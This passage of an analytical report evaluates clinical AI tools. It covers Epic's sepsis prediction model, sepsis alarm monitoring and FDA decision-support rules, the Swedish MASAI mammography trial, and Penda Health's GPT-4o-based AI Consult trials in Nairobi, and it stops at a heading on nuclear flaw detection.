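About seven alerts in eight were false. The negative predictive value of 95% was only slightly better than the 93% a hospital would have achieved by declaring every patient free of sepsis. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12.1%, and the absence of one lowered it only to 5.4%.

The alarm is most useful when it flags patients whom clinicians would otherwise treat late. It flagged 183 septic patients who did not receive timely antibiotics. They were 7% of all patients with sepsis, although some news reports could be read as saying 7% of those whom clinicians had missed. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each of these 183 patients.

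### Epic's reply, and what counts as early

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's objection that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that should come before real use. Epic argued that their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but that doctors and nurses on the ward would need a higher one. It also said the model would probably have caught the 183 patients.

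The argument about the threshold is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan Medicine's own operations committee chose a score of 6 for the hospital's alerts, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but added to the 1,709 misses, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument, provided that staff would have noticed and believed those alerts.

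Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but says that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay but not when it began, so it cannot be used to determine whether a warning came early or late.

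Kamran and colleagues showed how much the timing matters by changing only when they stopped counting the model's predictions. Their data covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
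| Until the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, if earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test that helps show how ill the patient is). In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. The model took antibiotics as an input, so a patient could get a high score because a doctor had already started treatment, in which case an alert would give the doctor no new information.

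Not all of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from this. Predicting earlier is harder, partly because the record holds less data. Patients had a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, against 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC still fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of the Epic model's drop might have happened to any model.

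The scoring method may also have contributed to the AUROC below 0.5, which would otherwise mean that septic patients tended to score lower than the rest. It uses each patient's highest score, and a patient whose doctor ordered a blood culture after two hours had less time to reach a high score than one who stayed for a week without sepsis. Even allowing for these effects, the study provides no evidence that the model helped clinicians at this hospital recognise sepsis sooner.

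### Other hospitals and a second version

Results elsewhere varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes research from three universities, which found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

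Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic's customers can train it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it prospectively on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set the threshold at each system to give 60% sensitivity.

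| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Septic encounters left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version ran silently on the same patients and reached AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. This is much better evidence of improvement than comparing 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021, because both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The score needed for 60% sensitivity also varied between hospitals, so one hospital can't use another's threshold.

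The last row of the table concerns patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them, so the researchers left them out. If the alarm can't help these patients, its overall sensitivity at Michigan is 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42%. Many of them may have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alarm, but a safety case would have to state the exclusion. The alert burden also stayed high, at 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

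Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the research definition they had trained the model on), 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. Under Sepsis-3, a threshold of 9 gave a positive predictive value of 11.4%. The positive predictive value was 6.8% under the quality-reporting definition and 5.9% under the CDC's, though the best-balanced threshold may differ for these two.

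These averages somewhat overstate the model's performance. In 68% of the 198,494 encounters, the emergency department sent the patient home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and reported no significant loss of performance before clinicians had recognised sepsis. That is true under Sepsis-3 if recognition means ordering blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they stopped counting at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which is still far better than 0.47. The 0.75 figure deserves the most attention because lactate was the order that most often came first in Kamran's data.

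The June 2026 preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC for the second version of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The per-patient figure uses the highest score from each patient's whole stay. The per-prediction figure is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding how to respond to a single score.

More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, by Epic's count, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second version.

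### Whether patients benefit

None of these studies measured whether the alarm improved treatment. A poor predictor could still help if staff respond to it well, and one small randomised study suggests this happened. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, clinicians at a single emergency department saw the Epic alerts for 285 patients but not for the other 313. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the Epic model that found no such gain, so the effect may depend on how a hospital uses the alerts.

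Two other systems have more evidence from real use. The first, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), screened 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years, including 9,805 with sepsis, and identified 82% of the septic patients. Doctors or advanced practice providers evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Use of the tool was associated with a 1.85-hour shorter median time to the first antibiotic order.

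That 89% is impressive, given how readily staff ignore alarms. The 1.85 hours are harder to interpret, because clinicians, not random assignment, determined how each alert was used. Doctors confirm an alert when they think the patient probably has sepsis, and they order antibiotics for the same reason, so the association would appear even if the alert had contributed nothing. Adjusting for how ill the patients were would help only to the extent that the record includes what the doctor saw at the bedside. Clinicians' characteristics were also strongly associated with adoption, so the comparison may partly be between prompt clinicians and slower ones.

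The second system, COMPOSER, is a deep learning model from the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared septic patients before and after two emergency departments began showing COMPOSER's alerts to nurses, covering 6,217 patients between January 2021 and April 2023. Mortality was 17% lower in relative terms afterwards, according to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*.

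A before-and-after design compares all the septic patients in each period, so doctors' choices about which alerts to act on do not bias the comparison. However, the effects of anything else that changed between the periods can be mistaken for effects of the alarm. Here the earlier period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when emergency departments had unusual patients and strained staff.

An alarm can also change which patients are counted as septic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 septic patients die, and that an alarm then leads staff to recognise another 200 milder cases, 4 of whom die, as they would have without it. Mortality falls from 10% to 8.7%, although the alarm has saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier before-and-after study of the Epic model. That study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and identified its patients by billing codes. The objection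 applies to COMPOSER to the extent that its alerts changed which patients staff tested and treated. Random assignment, as in the small Epic study, would resolve most of these doubts if the researchers followed every patient, not only those diagnosed with sepsis.

### How a validation goes out of date

A hospital validates its alarm on patients from a particular period, and its patients may change afterwards. During the pandemic, the number of Epic alerts shifted greatly, so the alarm would have seemed different to staff. Yet earlier work that Kamran and colleagues cite found that the model ranked patients with Covid-19 about as well as those without, so the AUROC hardly changed.

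Clinical practice can also change. For example, a model may have learned to treat a lactate order as a sign that a clinician suspects sepsis. If the hospital then starts measuring lactate in everyone who arrives with a fever, the order no longer indicates suspicion, and false alarms rise.

Software updates are a further problem because each new version is a new model. Local training creates still more versions. The second Epic model at Emory and the one at MetroHealth share a design but have different parameters, so a good result at Emory supports the training procedure but only indirectly supports the model that MetroHealth runs. Dutta and colleagues did not change their model during the test, so their results all describe the same version.

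COMPOSER has a partial safeguard, which labels a case indeterminate when the data look unlike its training data, for instance because values are missing or wrong (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). It can't catch a familiar input whose meaning has changed, like the lactate order.

When people act on an alarm, they change what happens to the patients, so monitoring the alarm by comparing its alerts with patient outcomes can mislead. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis, and an alarm flags 80 of those 100 along with 120 of the other 900.

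| What staff do after an alert | Flagged, recorded as septic | Flagged, not septic | Missed | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 120 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Treat early and prevent half the cases | 40 | 160 | 20 | 67% | 20% |
| Order tests and drugs that add 30 cases to the record | 110 | 90 | 20 | 85% | 55% |

The model is the same in all three rows. In the second, its performance appears to decline because its alerts helped patients, and retraining it on these records would train it to rate those patients as low risk. The third row can arise because Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it from records, requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the false alarm is counted as correct.

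Wong and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 study that this could have inflated their results. They note that the sepsis rate did not change when the new version was introduced, and that the four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one. Both facts are reassuring, but the rate would also have stayed level if the two distortions had cancelled out.

A hospital can track some signals without outcome data, including missing inputs, the spread of scores, the number of alerts per ward and the share of alerts that staff evaluate. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether accuracy has changed.

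To measure accuracy, the hospital needs some patients whose care the alarm did not influence. It can run the model silently before launch, without showing staff the alerts, or withhold a random sample of alerts afterwards. Withholding alerts is difficult once staff rely on them. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently, but the hospitals needed alerts for patient care.

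The number of cases also limits what monitoring can detect. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC each week for about 24 weeks and found no drift. With roughly 240 Sepsis-3 cases a week, each weekly figure has a margin of error of about ±0.03 by a standard approximation, so a sharp fall would have been visible. The two smallest hospitals had about two cases a week each, too few for either to monitor accuracy on its own. Nobody saw the scores, so the check could not detect drift caused by people responding to alerts.

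### The American exemption for advice that clinicians can review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from US regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration interprets these criteria in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarizes the first as a requirement that the software not process medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. The second and third require it to work with medical information and to support recommendations to a health professional.

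The fourth criterion concerns review. The software's purpose must include enabling the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that, in the wording that Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reproduces, "it is not the intent that the HCP rely primarily" on it. (HCP stands for health care professional.)

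The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, which critics had attacked for adding conditions not in the Act. The agency did not ask for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger find unusual for changes of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). On 7 January, it also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports.

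A sepsis alarm may not qualify for the exemption. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight, and sepsis alarms are meant to prompt urgent action. At least one sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, has FDA authorisation. Its AUROC in external validation was 0.81, according to *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*.

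If software does count as a device, the law also lets its manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes to a model, how the manufacturer will test and introduce each one, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, which would suit a model that each hospital retrains. Exempt software needs no such plan, so a hospital using it has to find out for itself what an update has changed.

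The fourth criterion is about what the developer intends and what the clinician can do. It sets no minimum accuracy, and a developer can meet it without showing that anyone reviews the advice or makes better decisions as a result. The criterion may be a defensible way to decide which products the FDA should spend its time on, but meeting it is weak evidence that a product is safe, and the Epic case helps to explain why.

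Epic told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at its customers could already see the full formula and inputs of the first version. They would have seen a plausible list of clinical signs. Only a comparison with thousands of outcomes showed that the alarm missed two-thirds of the septic patients, and those patients had no alert to review.

When an alert does appear, reviewing it can help. A doctor who sees that a high score rests on antibiotics she ordered herself can disregard it. But with 21 to 35 alerts per case, few people will study the basis of each one, and it is unclear whether the clinicians who rejected most TREWS alerts rejected the right ones. To find out, researchers would have to give clinicians a known mixture of right and wrong advice and count their decisions, as they have done with the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis.

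## Trials of the whole decision in Swedish breast screening and Nairobi clinics

Random assignment would settle most of the doubts about sepsis alarms, and researchers have used it on a large scale to test two other tools. A trial in Sweden randomised more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. A trial in Nairobi randomised clinicians to work with or without a language model that checks their decisions.

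In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which cases or clinicians get the tool, then compare decisions or outcomes. Everything else about the two groups, including things nobody recorded, can differ only by chance, so a difference in results too large for chance must come from having the tool. For a screening aid, such a trial measures how often the reader and the aid together miss a cancer. That measurement already reflects how their errors overlap and how readers react to false alarms, so researchers don't have to assume or predict either.

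But the result is an average over the patients, staff, equipment and software version in the trial. It can hide losses for some patients, as the British trial of older computer prompts may have done. A trial also can't rule out harms that are too rare to show up among its participants or that appear after it ends.

### How the Swedish trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in the Swedish national programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the AI group, software called Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and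 above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves. Radiologists were told to recall women whose scores were in the highest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Readers saw the score from the start, and the researchers wanted it to influence them. A reader who knows that cancer is rare among low scores should recall fewer healthy women, and one who knows that it is common among high scores should miss fewer cancers. The makers of the older prompts had never intended this kind of influence. But a cancer with a low score goes to a single reader, who may miss it after learning that cancer is unlikely. Readers did not simply follow the software, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk group.

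The image archive assigned each examination to a group at random. The radiologists inevitably knew the group because they saw the software's scores, so each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then went to two readers as usual. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, so the result includes the effect of these failures.

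| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the published rates) | 82 | 93 |

Hernström and colleagues report that detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). Recalls rose by 8%, which was not statistically significant, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The study did not measure reading time, which would fall by less than 44% if radiologists spend longer on each examination when they read alone.

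### Cancers that surface after screening

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled round. It is the safety outcome because a woman who is not recalled has no further tests, so nobody learns of a missed cancer until she has symptoms or attends again. Not all interval cancers are readers' errors, because some were invisible or absent at screening, but randomisation should give both groups about the same number of those.

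*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval therefore had to be below 1.20, and it narrowly was. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would be about 1 extra case for every 3,000 women screened. Whether a programme should accept that possibility in return for 44% fewer readings depends on values as well as statistics.

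Tests of the model alone could have led people to expect more. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers and checked whether it had located the cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the Transpara version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers on past Norwegian images. But the software is calibrated to give that score to about a tenth of all women, far more than any programme would want to recall, so readers still have to pick out the cancers from among the false alarms.

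Finding more cancers at screening does not show whether women benefit. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers than the control group but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have put similar numbers of women with cancer in each group, so about 65 cancers in the AI group have no counterpart in the control group so far. Chance may explain some of this gap. Some of the extra cancers may be ones that standard reading would have found at a later round, and those women gain if earlier treatment helps. The rest would never have made anyone ill. Detecting them is called overdiagnosis, and it leads only to unnecessary treatment.

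Overdiagnosis also increases sensitivity, because a harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success. Gommers and colleagues calculate sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, and report 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355).

An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That inference is weak, because harmless cancers would also tend to be small and confined to the breast. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the lowest grade. Other results support the panel's view. Both groups had 3 of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, and the AI group had more triple-negative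 cancers (16 against 6), which have a poorer prognosis. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48), though that difference could be due to chance.

If most of the 65 cancers were simply found early, the control group should have more cancers in the next screening round. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead investigator, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study that round and the later incidence of advanced cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

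Lång's team is also running the same software on the control group's images. This should show how well readers did on low-scoring and high-scoring examinations with and without the software, and therefore whether knowing a low score makes them miss more cancers.

### Other readers, scanners and versions

The trial followed 105,934 women but only 16 radiologists. Eleven read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. All the images came from one model of scanner. Swedish programmes recall few women by international standards, so radiologists in other countries may start from a very different threshold for recall.

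Even the scores depend on the setting. ScreenPoint had calibrated Transpara to put about a tenth of examinations in each score group, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10. This share could differ at another site, which would change the workload and the number of cancers that get a second reader. A clinic can check this before launch by running the software on its own images without using the scores in patient care.

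Radiologists may also change how they read scans as they get used to the software. Detection was about 20% higher with AI in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves roughly 94 detected cancers in the AI group and 58 in the control group among the women who joined later, a ratio of about 1.6. With so few cancers, the rise could easily be due to chance.

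Results also depend on how a programme uses the scores. Hernström and colleagues cite prospective studies from Sweden and Hungary in which AI increased detection by only 4% to 5%, with software and procedures different from MASAI's. In one, the software sent high-scoring cases to a consensus meeting. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara has a different role than in MASAI, supplementing two human readers. MASAI therefore provides evidence for a particular procedure, and a hospital that uses the same software differently can't simply claim the same result.

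A German study covers more varied equipment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares 260,739 women screened with AI and 201,079 screened without it, on scanners from five manufacturers. The study did not randomise the women, so there is more doubt about whether the two groups were alike.

MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and the Norwegian study compares version 1.7 with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share fell slightly, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The newer version was better mainly on cancers that readers were already finding, and in the reader model for the older prompts, such an improvement barely reduces misses. It could matter more under MASAI's procedure, where a top score brings in a second reader,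 but a test on stored images can't show how many cancers a single reader would have missed.

### A language model that checks clinicians' decisions

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. A tool called AI Consult checks the patient's record as they fill it in, but the officers make every decision. When an officer moves on from a key field, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record so far to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, along with instructions, local guidelines and examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is a notice that the officer may open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.

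*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic, and the analysis included 57 officers with it and 49 without. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

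| Errors in | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5% to 27%) | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3% to 24%) | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are relative reductions, with 95% confidence intervals. The published figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

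However, the physicians judged only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers for missing details, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note can make the same care look better. When two OpenAI language models rated the notes, the reductions in treatment errors were larger than in the physicians' ratings, at 19% and 21.5%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because officers had adapted their notes to a language model.

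For the first month, officers mostly left the red alerts unresolved. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran silently. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached officers individually and told each one how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the silent group. Officers also learned to avoid some alerts, as the share of visits in which the tool gave red on its first check of some part of the record fell from 45% to 35%.

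Korom and colleagues attribute the larger effect in the main period to this campaign. However, the study did not randomise the campaign, and Penda had also fixed slow responses and unreliable pop-ups by then. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that chance could also explain the change in the effect on diagnosis and treatment. The result therefore applies to the tool together with the coaching, and a clinic that installed only the software should not expect the same. Visits also took considerably longer with the tool, typically 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it.

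Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients may also be poor judges of their treatment, since those who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere less often than those who did not (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

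Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, which cover only the problems that someone noticed. Reviewers found none in which the tool's advice caused harm. One patient died in each group after the tool produced red alerts. Nobody in the control group could see the alerts, and it is unclear whether the officer in the AI group saw them. In three other reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer course.

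OpenAI paid for the study, helped with the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several authors worked at OpenAI, and others at Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have influenced the result, but it still depended on the choice of what to measure. An independent trial that measured patients' outcomes would provide stronger evidence.

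### The later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which trial group it came from.

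Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI group did worse before adjustment and better after it, probably because the two groups were, by chance, spread unevenly across clinics. At Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw officers with the tool and only 24 saw officers without it. Adjusting for the clinic is sensible, but the apparent benefit then depends on a statistical model.

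The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Some officers in the control group may also have learned from the tool already, because the trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended. Penda offered no new incentives to follow the tool's advice this time.

The physicians again rated the notes better with the tool, and they were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But the trial found no significant difference in antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or in how officers diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they add to the doubt about how much an improvement in notes reflects better care. In Nigeria, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare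 Delivery?* by having physicians at the clinic examine the same patients and compare care plans from before and after language-model advice, and by using laboratory tests.

Agweyu and colleagues' expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%. Much of the possible benefit may therefore be lost when officers decide whether to follow good advice. Because the panel reviewed only alerts, its findings don't cover visits in which the tool should have raised an alert but did not.

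Thirty-three serious adverse events occurred during the trial, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. The abstract states that the assistance "was safe", but the discussion warns against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. This warning is justified because, by the formula for failure-free tests, finding no attributable harm among 4,693 patients supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that such harm affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,570. With Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that could still mean about 250 cases annually, even assuming reviewers would have recognised any such harm in the trial.

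Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. The tool may well have helped that child, but only a comparison of groups would reveal the visits in which an alert distracted an officer from something else.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Wrong advice was uncommon among the alerts that the Kenyan panel reviewed, so the trial provides little information about how officers respond to it. Experiments can supply wrong advice on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* covers a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. This is a single trial, and the review concludes that the evidence so far does not establish how large or lasting such effects are, but the result counts against treating a training course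 as a sufficient safeguard.

The comparison group affects what such an experiment can show. Suppose that physicians diagnose 80% of cases correctly without advice, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. An experiment that gave half of them correct advice and the other half wrong advice would find a gap of 30 percentage points. But wrong advice costs only 20 points compared with having no tool, because the other 10 are a benefit of correct advice. If a share q of the advice is wrong in real use, the tool helps on average when

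0.9(1 − q) + 0.6q > 0.8,

which means when q is below one third. An experiment therefore has to include physicians without advice, and someone has to measure q in the clinic.

Correct advice does not always help much either. The same review describes a randomised trial in which physicians working through written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

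### Justifying a fixed model and a replaceable one

Both tools advise a person who decides, and both have been through a large randomised trial, but they are very different things to justify.

| | Transpara in MASAI | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Mammograms from one model of scanner | Whatever the officer has typed about any patient |
| Output | A score and marks on the image | A colour, a reason and a suggested action |
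| Learned component | Version 1.7.0 | GPT-4o, run by OpenAI |
| How researchers established the right answer | Biopsies and a cancer registry | Physicians' judgement and telephone follow-up |

In breast screening, testers can sort cancers by size, type and breast density and check that each group has enough cases. Patients at a primary care clinic, however, can have almost any condition or combination of conditions, and officers describe them in their own words. An average over 9,347 patients is therefore weak evidence about any one serious condition. The trial also excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment.

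Korom and colleagues present AI Consult as "model-agnostic", meaning that Penda can switch to a better or cheaper language model without rebuilding the tool. In a safety case, this flexibility is a defeater, because the evidence concerns GPT-4o with a particular set of instructions. Those instructions define what deserves a red alert, and a new model may apply them differently. If it produced red alerts twice as often, officers might start dismissing them without reading them, even if its medical knowledge were better.

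The randomised trial may have tested more than one version of the model. Agweyu and colleagues describe it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began on 22 April. Either the model changed during the trial or the description is inexact. They call their results a benchmark for a moment in time and expect newer versions to do better. Newer versions could plausibly give better advice, but the GPT-4 experiment is a reason not to assume that they will lead to better decisions.

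Parts of a trial remain useful after the model changes. The control group's results still show how often clinicians err or patients deteriorate without the tool, as long as practice stays the same. Lessons about timing probably carry over too. Penda found that advice came too late if the officer had already explained the plan to the patient, and that would be true of any model. The size of the benefit and the absence of observed harm do not automatically carry over.

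For a screening tool, a developer can narrow this gap by running the new version on the trial's images. The AI group in MASAI had 420 women with known cancers. Suppose the new version gave a different score or different marks for only 10 of them, and readers responded to unchanged output as they did before. The number of missed cancers could then change by at most 10, or 2.4 percentage points of sensitivity. The assumption about readers is reasonable for a small update, but it would fail if the new version raised so many extra false alarms that readers began to discount its marks.

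Replaying old cases works less well for AI Consult. Two models will rarely give the same advice in the same words, so physicians would have to judge whether each difference matters. The stored record is also no longer a fair test after the first alert, because officers revised their notes in response to GPT-4o, and different advice would have led them to write something else.

Penda could run a new model silently to see how often it gives red, and then randomise officers to the old or new model. This would work for common errors, but Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths. Enrolling that many would take well over two years at the 2025 pace, and Penda may want to replace the model before then.

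## Qualifying flaw detection for nuclear inspections

A nuclear plant can't judge a crack detector by its outcomes, as Penda can slowly do with its tool, because real cracks are rare and a missed one may stay hidden for years. European plants therefore test inspection systems in advance on metal with known flaws. They have had a common method for this since 1995 and guidance for machine-learning components since 2021.

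### Cracks in the reactor's lid

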